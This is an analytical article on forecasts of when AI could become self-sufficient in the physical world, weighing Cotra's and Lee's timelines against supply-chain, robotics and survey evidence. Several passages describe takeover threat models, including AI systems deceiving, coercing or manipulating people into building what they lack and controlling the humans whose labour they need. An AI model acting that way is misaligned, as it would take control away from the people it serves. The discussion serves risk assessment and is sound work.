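# When AI Could Control Enough Robots, Factories and Spacecraft to Threaten Humanity

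## What an AI would need in the physical world

An AI takeover is a scenario in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will, whether or not anyone dies. Much of the writing on the subject is about whether future systems would attempt this. A separate dispute is about what an AI system far better than any person at planning, science and persuasion would need, besides its intelligence, to overpower humanity, and how many years would pass before it could have those things.

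Such a system would start without a body, as software running on chips in buildings that people build, power and repair. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a June 2026 debate between Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee about how long this dependence will last. Cotra works at METR, which measures what AI systems can do. Lee is a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI and has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots for years. Their estimates differ by decades, but they largely agree about what AI depends on now.

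### What keeps AI running today

The most visible part is the data centre, a building full of servers, cables and cooling equipment. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, says industry leaders have come to see labour as a constraint as binding as chips and power, because nobody can wire, cool or commission a data centre without electricians, pipefitters, ventilation technicians, welders and labourers. Once the building is running, technicians' daily work includes moving racks into place, laying cable, diagnosing and repairing servers, and tracing faults in optical fibre links, according to Duke Capital Partners' job advertisement *Data Center Operations Technician*.

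Robots have begun to do some of the work of building and running data centres. Data Center Frontier's *How Robotics Is Re-Engineering Data Center Construction and Operations* (2026) describes machines that drill on building sites and others that patrol finished halls and take environmental readings. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) reports that Meta is trying robots on harder jobs, including swapping network cables, restarting servers, reseating hardware and cutting power to equipment. Meta's trials of two-armed robots on cabling work in Altoona, Iowa, go back to June 2025. One worker estimated that a robot that succeeded at swapping cables could replace up to 80 per cent of some workloads. For now, the machines are slower than technicians, struggle with cables on the floor and need people to open doors for them or guide them between buildings, according to tbreak, citing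 WIRED. Techstrong.it adds that they work under human supervision. Such robots may save wages, but a data centre that uses them still depends on people.

The chips in the servers eventually fail, so an AI population that could not replace them would shrink. Most advanced chips come from the Taiwanese company TSMC, whose factories, known as fabs, build circuits on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Automatic carriers already move the wafers and software schedules the machines, but TSMC still employed 90,557 people at the end of 2025, including 44,690 professionals and 24,917 technicians. The company also buys raw wafers, gases, chemicals, lithographic materials and polishing slurry from five major suppliers in each category, and every supplier has its own workforce and suppliers. TSMC uses nearly 10 per cent of Taiwan's electricity. Focus Taiwan reported in June 2026 that the company's chairman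 worries Taiwan's low birth rate will leave too few engineers and technicians.

The fabs in turn depend on machines that very few companies can make. The Dutch company ASML is the only manufacturer of extreme ultraviolet lithography systems, which print the smallest features on the most advanced chips. According to its *Strategic report* for 2025, ASML has more than 44,000 employees and 5,100 suppliers. An idle machine can cost its owner thousands of euros a minute. ASML's *Customer support* describes a staff of around 10,000 who keep customers' machines running day and night, with spare parts stored nearby so that ASML can deliver more than 99 per cent of requested parts within 24 hours.

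Some of what these people know is tacit knowledge, know-how they have never written down. ASML wants to keep a line of machines from the early 1990s in service until at least 2035, but the engineers who understood them are retiring, so the company has had to recover old documentation and reverse-engineer its own equipment. Lee thinks that if every employee of the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. Nobody can test that estimate, and Cotra answers that AI systems could learn much of this know-how on the job before they had to work without humans.

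Electricity depends on a much larger workforce. The energy sector employed 76 million people in 2024, more than half of them in applied technical jobs such as electrician, pipefitter or power-line worker. The International Energy Agency found that current uses of AI do little to reduce the need for such workers, because building, operating and maintaining energy equipment is mostly manual. The IMF's *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (2025) puts data centres' share of global electricity supply at about 1.5 per cent. But the number of workers AI needs can't be calculated as 1.5 per cent of 76 million, or roughly 1.1 million, because the same crews repair transmission lines for cities and data centres, and a smaller grid would not need proportionally fewer kinds of skill.

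The power plants and fabs depend on mines, and on the transport that links everything together. Wafers start as very pure quartz from a few specialised mines. Lee also includes the people who climb poles to replace fibre-optic cable or squeeze through crawl spaces to connect it. He is struck by how scattered these jobs are. If a robot does 99 per cent of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody still has to be there to do the rest.

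### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026 Cotra proposed a milestone that covers this whole chain, self-sufficient AI, which she defined as a population of AI systems with enough chips, power plants, factories and robots to keep running and multiplying if every human died. Robots would have to maintain the power supply and the buildings, and replace whatever wore out. The AI systems could run more copies of themselves for a while by writing more efficient software, but after that they would have to mine quartz, make wafers, etch chips, and build data centres and new sources of power. To keep growing, they would also need substitutes for materials that ran short, and protection against rare dangers such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage electrical grids.

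Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, similarly defines artificial general intelligence as AI that could carry on civilisation by itself if all humans suddenly vanished and it found itself in a robot body, according to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik*. His test concerns only ability and assumes the AI already has a body, whereas Cotra's also depends on how widely people have put AI and robots to work. For example, an AI system might be able to run power stations through robots while human crews still ran them all. If those people then died, the system might not manage to build and place enough robots before the grid failed. Cotra considers it an advantage that her definition depends on deployment. She expects companies to automate the production of AI as soon as they can, so anyone who expects slow adoption disagrees with her about the future, and a test of ability alone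 would hide that disagreement.

Self-sufficiency matters to the takeover debate because AI systems that killed everyone before achieving it would soon lose electricity and stop running. A system might still do so if it misjudged its position or didn't value its own survival. AI systems could, however, take over without being self-sufficient. Rulers have always lived on other people's labour, and Cotra accepts that AI systems could hold lasting control while humans still did essential physical work. The systems might then become self-sufficient by deceiving or coercing people into building what they lacked.

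### Degrees of independence

Independence from human labour comes in degrees, and in another post of 2026 in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra marks off three of them by asking what would happen to a sector if all the people left it. Farming is her example. Tractors and harvesters contribute so much that without them yields would probably fall by well over 90 per cent. But if no human could do farm work, output would fall by 100 per cent, exactly as it would have done in the year 1000, because the machines would sit in the fields. (The two losses can add up to more than 100 per cent because farmers and machines each make the other more productive.)

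Adequacy is the point at which machines can first produce even a little without humans, so removing the humans would cut output by less than 100 per cent. At parity, removing the machines would reduce output more than removing the humans. A sector that would lose 60 per cent of its output without humans and 95 per cent without machines has passed parity, though humans still add a lot to its output. Supremacy comes when output would rise if the humans left. Chess has already reached this stage, because a person who helps a chess program can only make it play worse.

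Cotra applies the scale to what she calls AI production, the entire chain from power plants to finished chips. Adequacy in that chain is close to self-sufficiency, but not the same. Machines that made a few chips a year without human help would be adequate, but the AI population would still shrink if old chips failed faster than new ones were made. Machines could also reach adequacy without anyone noticing, because nobody hands a fab over to machines that can barely run it.

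A weaker milestone, the number of humans a given AI population still needs, may be easier to track. Cotra guesses that the number today is tens of millions. The kind of worker also matters, since experienced fab engineers are much harder to replace than untrained people who wear cameras and earpieces and do what an AI tells them. She would like someone to map the whole supply chain, count the people at each step and track the total over time. If the total fell to a few thousand, a small group of coerced or willing helpers would be enough to keep the AI systems running.

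### Arrival time and build-out time

Every forecast of self-sufficient AI contains two estimates. Arrival time is how long it will take until AI and robots can do all the necessary physical work. Build-out time is how much longer it will take until enough robots and factories exist. Lee, for example, thinks a humanoid robot (one shaped roughly like a person, meant for places and tools made for people) with all the needed abilities is still far off. Once a working prototype exists, he estimates it will take another 10 to 20 years to get 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired robots into use.

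People can agree on one of these estimates and still make forecasts that are decades apart. For example, two forecasters might both expect fully capable robots in 2035, and both assume that 100,000 will exist by then and that AI would need 100 million to manage without people. The fleet would have to grow a thousandfold, which takes about ten doublings. If the first forecaster expects it to double every year and the second expects it to double every four years, their forecasts are 2045 and 2075. A third forecaster might also expect yearly doubling but not expect capable robots until 2065, and would also say 2075. A breakthrough in robotic hands could bring the third forecast forward by decades, but the second by ten years at most. Proof that factories can expand quickly would move the second forecast much more than the third.

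The first two forecasters differ only over doubling time, which is how long a quantity growing at a steady rate takes to double. Cotra gives the example of a factory system that makes 1,000 robots in one year, 2,000 in the next and 4,000 in the year after. At that pace yearly output passes a million after ten years. For a fleet that grows steadily, the general rule is:

build-out time = doubling time × log₂(robots needed ÷ robots at the start)

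The logarithm is the number of doublings. If AI turned out to need a billion robots instead of 100 million, the build-out would take about 3.3 more doublings, adding a little over three years to the first forecast and about thirteen to the second. That would lengthen the build-out by a third, whereas a tenfold increase in the doubling time would make it ten times as long.

Real industries grow less evenly than this. Factories have to use some of their capacity to replace robots that break down after a week. The two periods can also overlap. Cotra points out that manufacturers already make humanoid robots in the thousands or tens of thousands. If those robots mainly lack good enough software, some of the fleet could already exist when the software is ready. Lee thinks that the bodies also fall short, especially the hands, in which case few of the robots needed have been built.

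Lee and others who stress the difficulty of physical work expect AI to depend on human labour for decades. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within about ten years. Others argue that AI systems could take control before they are self-sufficient, while people still run the mines, power plants and fabs.

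## The case that independent physical capacity is decades away

In the Cotra and Lee debate, Lee put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10 per cent. His median was 50 years, or about 2076, and he gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it will never happen. He found it hard to choose numbers, and he based them on an intuition he formed while reporting on driverless cars and delivery robots, which took longer to spread than he and many others had expected.

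Lee expects a shortage of robot bodies, so his forecast could hold even if AI became as intelligent as people. Before the debate he said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years. Since he allows 10 to 20 years for the build-out, most of his 50 years must be the wait for a robot good enough to mass-produce. If such a robot appeared in 2035, his reasoning would give a date between 2045 and 2055.

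### Why Lee expects a long wait

Lee thinks current humanoid robots have inadequate hands and also wear out too soon. He describes a prototype that costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on its battery and needs repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades.

Better motors and metal may never close that gap. Aeroplanes outdo birds in some respects, but nobody is close to building an artificial bird that flies as efficiently as a real one and can land on a branch. Lee thinks a machine with all the abilities of a human body, including the ability to heal a cut finger, might likewise need a different kind of technology that takes decades to develop. He doesn't predict that such a machine will never exist, because enough intelligent AI would probably find a way to build it.

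Progress in robotics would not necessarily make AI independent either. For most tasks, a company can already buy a specialised machine that is cheaper and sturdier than a humanoid and does 90 per cent of the work if a person sets a box of parts beside it. Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of each job this way, hire people for the rest and expand the whole system. He accepts that an AI could run a society through willing human helpers a decade or more before robots could replace them, but guesses that it would need tens of millions of helpers.

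This is probably the hardest part of his case to answer, because it holds even if robotics goes well. But a system that relies on people for a small share of its work needs more of them as it grows. If people do 1 per cent of the work and output rises a hundredfold, the system needs as many people as it did before any automation. Beyond that point, a shortage of workers would make the last 1 per cent very profitable to automate, though whether anyone could do so would still depend on how capable the robots were.

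### Sidewalk robots and driverless cars

Around 2020 Lee visited George Mason University to see the sidewalk robots of Starship Technologies, a delivery company unrelated to SpaceX's rocket. The robots are wheeled boxes that deliver lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and Lee wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later the company is far bigger, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, but since the hardware needed no breakthrough, he suspects a mixture of the engineering needed to make the robots more reliable, the labour needed to maintain them, and thin profit margins.

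The thin margins limit what this case can prove. A robot that delivers a sandwich saves very little money, but one that could help run a chip factory might save a lot. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, raised this with Lee, who wasn't sure that labor limits the factories' output. If it doesn't, replacing workers would save wages without producing many more chips.

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, is better evidence, since its market is plainly large. Lee recalls that about ten years ago its software already handled 99 per cent of cases correctly, and that people found it very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99 per cent. According to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), Waymo had worked on driverless cars for 14 years by 2023 without matching human drivers.

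Waymo has since expanded quickly. Its service was open to the public in 14 cities by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). A month later, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) counted 15 metropolitan areas, with about a dozen more American cities and ten other countries to follow. In California alone, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 357,000 a week, according to state regulator data cited in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). The article also noted that the cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger.

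*Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to use some of the $5 billion it had just borrowed to reach 20,000 by the end of 2027. That would be 2.3 doublings in 14 months, or one about every six months. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) also mentions a target of 8,000 vehicles by the end of 2026. Waymo had about ten weeks left to double its fleet and meet that target.

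If Waymo comes close to these targets, its history will support Lee's claim about arrival time much better than the claim about build-out time. Reliable software took well over a decade, but the fleet could then grow fast. Humanoid robot fleets might not grow as fast, because Waymo fits its computers and sensors to finished vans bought from an industry that already makes vehicles by the million, and humanoid robots have no comparable industry yet.

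Both of Lee's cases are among the more advanced uses of robots. In a 2026 assessment for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain found that companies already use robots commercially for navigation tasks such as food delivery, but not for most industrial and household tasks. If delivery robots and taxis took this long, robots that repair power lines could well take longer.

For another comparison, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list six improvements in transistors and how long each took to go from an early prototype to high-volume manufacturing. The shortest took about 12 years and the longest about 40. But early laboratory prototypes are often far from usable products, so these intervals include much of what Lee would count as waiting for an adequate robot.

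### The record of past forecasts

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also collected 31 predictions, made between 1940 and 2023, of when self-driving cars would arrive. They graded 27 as too optimistic and could not yet grade the other four. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, made eight of the 31, and seven of his had already failed. The heads of Ford, BMW and Lyft said in 2016 that the cars would arrive by 2021. Lyft gave up its self-driving programme in 2021, and Argo AI, which Ford had backed, shut down in 2022.

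A list like this can't show how often people are too pessimistic, since nobody can yet grade a prediction for 2050. The grades also depend on what counts as the arrival of self-driving cars. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took some of the predictions to mean that the cars would be widespread or on sale, and they concede that pilot taxi services might make a few of these predictions true.

The size of the errors is more useful. If Waymo's 2026 service counts as arrival, predictions made between 1940 and 1973 were wrong by 33 to 66 years. A Waymo director who predicted in 2014 that self-driving cars would come between 2017 and 2020 was wrong by six to nine years, or less if a smaller service counts. So forecasters were still too optimistic once working cars were on the roads, but by years instead of decades. Lee's median of 50 years makes sense only if the humanoid robot of 2026 is more like the self-driving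 car of 1956 than that of 2014.

Forecasters also overlook parts of the jobs they expect AI to do. In 2016 the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. By 2023 American regulators had approved about 200 algorithms for radiology, but the world was short of radiologists. Kevin Fischer, who obtained one of the early approvals, explained that radiologists also discuss their findings with other doctors and can learn to recognise a rare condition from a single example. These tasks resemble Lee's last 1 per cent, even though radiology requires little physical work.

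The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has published dated predictions about driverless cars, robots and spaceflight since 2018 and grades them every January. He considers humanoid robots one of the two biggest concentrations of hype today. He argues that domestic electrification, commercial air travel and container shipping each needed more than 50 years of continuous deployment at scale to reshape the world economy. But AI could become self-sufficient without reshaping the whole economy. It would need enough robots for its own mines, power plants, factories and transport, but not for restaurants or hospitals.

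### Ten conditions multiplied together

Allyn-Feuer, then a director of AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, wrote their essay for a contest run by the foundation Open Philanthropy. The contest question was how likely it was that, by 2043, people could quickly train AI to do nearly all valuable tasks at about human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call this transformative AGI and set the cost limit at $25 an hour, including any robot body the work requires.

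They list ten conditions and multiply the probabilities, each on the assumption that the earlier conditions hold:

P(all) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × P(A₃ given A₁ and A₂) × …

| Condition, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| Researchers find a way for AI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| AI costs less than $25 an hour to run, per human equivalent | 16% |
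| Companies invent and mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

They imagined AI doing a tenth of the world's work, the equivalent of 500 million people working 2,000 hours a year. If 80 per cent of those jobs needed a robot, robots would have to work 800 billion hours a year. If each robot lasted 20,000 hours, factories would have to make 40 million a year, and each could cost no more than $200,000 to keep the cost of the body to $10 an hour. That price looked attainable, since they guessed that Boston Dynamics' Atlas humanoid might sell for about $200,000, and Tesla was talking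 of $20,000 for its own. They worried more about scale, because Tesla had taken 13 years to get from its first car to a million cars a year. Still, they gave robots a 60 per cent chance, which suggests they were more optimistic about robots than Lee is.

The lowest figure, 16 per cent, concerns the cost of computing. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that a human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second, and that an AI of human ability might cost about $1 million an hour to run on 2023 hardware. Reducing that to $25 an hour would require a 40,000-fold improvement. They expected hardware to improve at most a hundredfold within 15 years, so the rest would have to come from more efficient software.

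Critics of this kind of calculation object that multiplying a long chain of probabilities nearly always gives a small number. Ten conditions at 80 per cent each come to 11 per cent, and ten at 60 per cent come to 0.6 per cent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit this, and reply that the method is sound if each figure assumes that the earlier conditions hold. They are right, but such figures are hard to estimate. In a world with cheap AI that learns faster than people, the AI could help design robots and chip factories, so the probabilities for those steps should be much higher than in the world of 2023. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did assume that such a world would build factories and power plants far faster, but they also thought AGI would make war and regulation more likely, which lowered other figures.

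The 16 per cent and the 46 per cent both depend on the same unknown, how much computing AI of human ability needs. If it needs much less than a brain, it will be cheap to run and will also need fewer chips and power plants, so anyone who raises the first estimate for this reason should raise the second as well.

Some of this reasoning has become outdated since 2023, mostly on software and computing. In May 2026 METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model succeeded 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take human experts about three hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Companies sell such work for a tiny fraction of $1 million an hour. An AI with every human ability might still cost far more, but the brain now looks like a poor guide to the cost of skilled work on a computer.

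The 40 per cent estimate for faster learning has a similar problem. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders feared that an AI might need 20 to 30 years of practice to become a chemist or a lawyer, as people do, which would delay such systems until about 2073. AI has learned software skills in far less time. The worry is more plausible for physical work. In their example, an AI chef cannot bake a hundred soufflés one after another any faster than a human can. Many robots could practise at once and share what they learned, but they would lose some of the benefit of correcting each attempt before the next.

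Their doubts about driverless cars have held up worst. They wrote that it was not obvious that AI drivers would match human cost and quality by 2043, and they took Alphabet's search for outside investors as a sign that Waymo was struggling. They added in a footnote that commercial success within the decade would not surprise them.

Setting the first three conditions, on algorithms, learning and running cost, at 100 per cent and leaving the other seven unchanged raises the estimate from 0.4 per cent to about 10 per cent. The result of under 1 per cent therefore came mainly from doubts about software and computing, and the essay supports long robot timelines less than its title suggests. The essay also describes transformative AGI as rather likely by 2100. Its milestone differs from self-sufficiency, since an AI population that had to survive without humans would not need to undercut human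 wages, but would need the entire supply chain from mines to chips.

### What expert surveys measure

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results. The survey asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047. It asked others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation, and their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2116. Both questions covered physical work.

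These answers are now three years old, but the survey was still the most recent large one when *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* appeared in April 2026. Nine months earlier, in a reply to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), Grace had written that results from a 2024 survey should be out soon.

A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so a gap of 69 years between the two answers is strange. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats the later date as requiring economic deployment as well as ability. But Grace and colleagues told both groups to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, and they do not know what caused the gap. One possible cause is the order of the questions. The people who gave dates for all occupations had first considered truck drivers,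 surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last. Thinking about a job that is hard to automate may make full automation seem further away.

The estimates also depended on the form of the answer. Respondents who named the year by which the all-tasks milestone would have a given probability put even odds 17 years away, while those who gave the probability for a given year put them 34 years away.

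In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a milestone that excludes physical work. To meet it, AI must outperform professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, or 2047 among superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions.

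Because the forecast is conditional, a forecaster who held both of the median expert's views would give only a 40 per cent chance by 2050 (80 per cent of 50 per cent), and would not reach even odds until some time between 2050 and 2065. Questions about what a panel will later agree on are also easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the project, after readers pointed out an error involving another question of this type.

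| Milestone | Who answered | Physical work | Date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | AI researchers, 2023 | Included | 2047 |
| Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | AI researchers, 2023 | Included | 2116 |
| AI outperforms top professionals in non-physical work | AI experts, 2026 | Left out | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI outperforms top professionals in non-physical work | Superforecasters, 2026 | Left out | 2047, if before 2100 |

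If the forecasts are taken literally, the experts of 2026 expect AI to master office work three years later than the researchers of 2023 expected it to master everything. The two groups were different people, but the comparison shows how imprecise these dates are. None of them is a forecast of self-sufficient AI. The 2023 questions cover only when the capabilities would arrive, not how long the build-out would take. Yann Riviere, a professional forecaster commenting on employment forecasts in Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, pointed out that eliminating seven million jobs would require a lot of robots, whatever their capabilities.

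### Checkpoints on the way to full automation

If the long estimates are right, people will have decades to see self-sufficient AI coming and prevent it. In 2023, *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, gave this as one reason not to make extinction by AI a global priority. They write that one species wipes out another by competing for resources, hunting and over-consumption, or changing the climate or habitat. They think none of this applies to AI today. They argue that people supply AI with its energy, chips and networks, and that a superintelligent system would presumably understand this and try to preserve humanity.

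They accept that this might change if mining, shipping, power plants, chip factories and data centre construction all ran without people. But they expect getting there to take a long time, because robots can't be copied almost instantly or improved automatically the way software can. Each major step would be a natural point for people to intervene.

The steps towards full automation should at least give good warning. California's regulator publishes figures on driverless rides, for example, and Cotra's proposed count of the workers AI still needs would also help people see full automation coming. The steps are less reliable as opportunities to stop, because the companies deciding whether to take each one expect to profit from it. Waymo has borrowed billions to expand, and Lee agrees with Cotra that companies will try to automate the production of AI chips, which are in short supply.

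It would also be hard to say which step to refuse. A company that replaces the last cable technician in one data centre saves some wages and leaves AI almost as dependent on humans as before. A government that forbade this would immediately deny its companies those savings, while a rival country might allow it. Regulators can slow a physical technology, and Lee names regulatory approval as one reason driverless taxis need years to spread. But regulators judge whether a car is safe, which has little to do with how many people AI still needs. Even Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who expected AGI's arrival to make regulation much more likely, gave only a 30 per cent chance that regulation would derail it before 2043.

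Richards and colleagues consider the objection that an AI might manipulate people into building what it lacks. They propose teaching people to recognise manipulation and developing software against it, as companies already do with phishing. They add that guessing at a superintelligence's tactics does not lead to concrete safeguards. These defences seem worth having, but nobody knows whether they would work against a system far more persuasive than any human. The argument from dependence also does not rule out the kind of takeover that Cotra describes, in which AI systems control the people whose labour they need.

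## The case for independence within about ten years

In January 2026 Cotra wrote that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. She thinks that if a plague killed every human at the start of 2036, AI systems could probably survive, grow and evolve for centuries. In her predictions in Planned Obsolescence that month, she gave self-sufficient AI a 2.5 per cent chance of existing by the end of 2026.

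She expects AI to automate AI research first. The resulting systems would learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. Companies would then use them to automate power plants and chip and robot factories because doing so would be profitable.

### Cotra's dates

Cotra applies adequacy, parity and supremacy to both AI research and AI production, giving six milestones. When she set them out in Planned Obsolescence, she thought AI research was very close to adequacy and might already have reached it. She expected it in the next couple of years, parity a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. She puts supremacy in production well after self-sufficiency. By then, she thinks, every country would rely on a fully automated military, and AI systems could easily take over the world if they wanted to.

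Her median is early 2030 for research parity and mid-2032 for production parity, according to *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, an early 2026 Redwood Research post by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt's own medians were early 2031 and late 2034, but his second milestone is harder because it also covers everything needed to win a war.

Cotra's two medians are about two and a half years apart, but she may expect a shorter gap between the milestones. Greenblatt explains that each milestone has some chance of taking a very long time, and these chances add up and push the later median back. In one of his forecasts, the medians for two milestones are 3.5 years apart, yet he expects the second to follow the first by about 1.75 years if the first arrives before 2035.

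The 2032 date is also a stronger claim than "within ten years". Machines that have reached parity can by definition produce something without people. But in her June 2026 debate with Lee, Cotra still gave a 50 per cent chance of self-sufficiency in ten years. The two estimates are consistent if machines could make a few chips alone several years before they could make enough to replace the ones that fail. Otherwise, her dates are uncertain by a few years even as a record of her own opinion.

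### Automating AI research

Cotra thinks that at research parity AI companies would in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands, and that progress would become massively faster. There is now some evidence that progress is accelerating. METR recently estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures and converts them into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone.

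On Cotra's scale, that is a large contribution but probably not parity. If AI multiplies the pace of research by 1.7, removing it would slow research by about 40 per cent. For parity, removing the human researchers would have to slow research by less than that, so AI systems alone would already have to sustain about 60 per cent of the current pace. The estimate is also rough. METR would not be surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold, which the same conversion turns into an AI contribution of 1.2-fold to 2.4-fold.

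A shortage of computing power could stop the acceleration. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026) that nobody knows whether progress would fizzle out or shoot up if there were far more research talent than computing power for it to use. Poor judgement could also hold AI back. Greenblatt gave AI agents two very large software projects, and they did what he judged to be 3 to 12 months of useful human work. On a difficult AI research task, they made only a few days' to just over a week's progress, mostly because they were bad at finding ideas and choosing between them.

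### From code to physical skills

The least tested part of Cotra's argument is that the new systems would learn to operate robots, run mines and make semiconductors from orders of magnitude less data. She uses office work as a precedent. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess separately, with specialised methods, but language models learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at around the same time because companies trained them on a very broad range of text. She expects physical work to follow the same course, from factory machines that repeat one movement, to cars that can only drive, and then to general-purpose robots.

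Success in mathematics and programming is weak evidence for this, because AI has advanced fastest on tasks that are easy and cheap to check. Redwood Research's explanation is that companies can train a model on millions of attempts if a computer can mark them, and the finished model can write its own tests and correct its work until it passes. In March 2026 Greenblatt estimated that AI succeeded half the time on easily checked programming tasks that need few new ideas and would take a person between a month and several years. These tasks were about 20 times longer than those at which AI succeeded half the time in METR's usual set. AI succeeded nine times out of ten only on far shorter tasks.

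Most physical work does not allow this kind of repetition. A program that fails a test can run again in seconds, but a robot that drops a tray of wafers destroys them. Some physical results are easy to check, such as whether a server restarts after a repair, but every attempt still takes time and wears out equipment. A system that works only half the time is also of little use in a power station. AI's skill at coding is therefore better evidence that it could do the mental part of industrial jobs, such as diagnosing a fault or planning a repair, than the physical part.

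But even if skill in programming doesn't transfer directly to robot hands, Cotra's argument can hold as long as AIs can do the research needed to invent better ways of learning. If they do, how slowly today's robots learn will be a poor guide to the robots of 2032. Her argument would fail if physical skills need large amounts of data that only slow practice can supply. It would also fail if, as Lee thinks, the robots' bodies are inadequate, since no learning method can add touch sensors to a hand.

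Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, doubts that AI will soon surpass every human expert. But he expects that by the end of 2027 AI will control robots well enough to do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Repairing a lithography machine would be much harder. Even so, Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040, much closer to Cotra's forecast than to Lee's.

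Cotra also sees a possible route that does not need robots. Superintelligent systems, far better than the best humans at practically all mental work, might direct laboratory research and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She finds it hard to give this a very low probability. It is also hard to forecast, because there is no existing production or growth rate to extrapolate.

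### Whether companies would automate the whole chain

Cotra expects AI companies to have a strong reason to automate chip production. They already strain TSMC's capacity, and she thinks TSMC is not expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects in a year or two. Robots that could build and run chip factories would let companies add them in countries without enough trained workers.

Cotra also doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay widespread adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the necessary abilities existed. She argues that the industry has few consumer regulations and a culture that favors new technology. AI developers are already automating their own research as aggressively as they can, and she guesses that chip designers are doing the same. If a supplier moved too slowly, an AI company could enter that business itself.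 She calls the length of the delay an open research problem.

Her reasons apply much better to AI developers and chip designers than to mines, electrical grids and building sites. A grid operator has to keep power running to millions of households and answers to a regulator if it fails. Mines need permits, and their owners buy machinery to last for many years. An AI company that bought a mine could decide to automate it, but it would still need the permits and the robots.

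Collier, the debate's moderator, raised a related problem. The chain includes thousands of minor components, and for many of them nobody has much incentive to train an AI to do the work. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would do these jobs. That is a good answer if such robots exist, because a company could then automate a small quartz mine without developing anything new. But the short delay then depends on robots that have already learned to do almost any physical job.

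A couple of years is also very little time to build the robots. If the number of robots doubled every year, a chain that needed 100 million after two years would have to start with 25 million. Cotra replies that companies will already have automated much of the chain with earlier AI systems by then, so the final generation would fit into a nearly ready system. Automation with humanoids has barely begun. Most humanoids sold today can't do much useful work, and buyers mainly want them for research or marketing, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?*. Cotra's timetable requires companies to buy millions of robots before robots can do everything, or to get most of the work done with other machines.

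### The robot economy in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is the best-known scenario describing such a build-out. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. By late 2027, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), one of the company's systems makes a year's worth of AI research breakthroughs every week. Superintelligence follows by early 2028.

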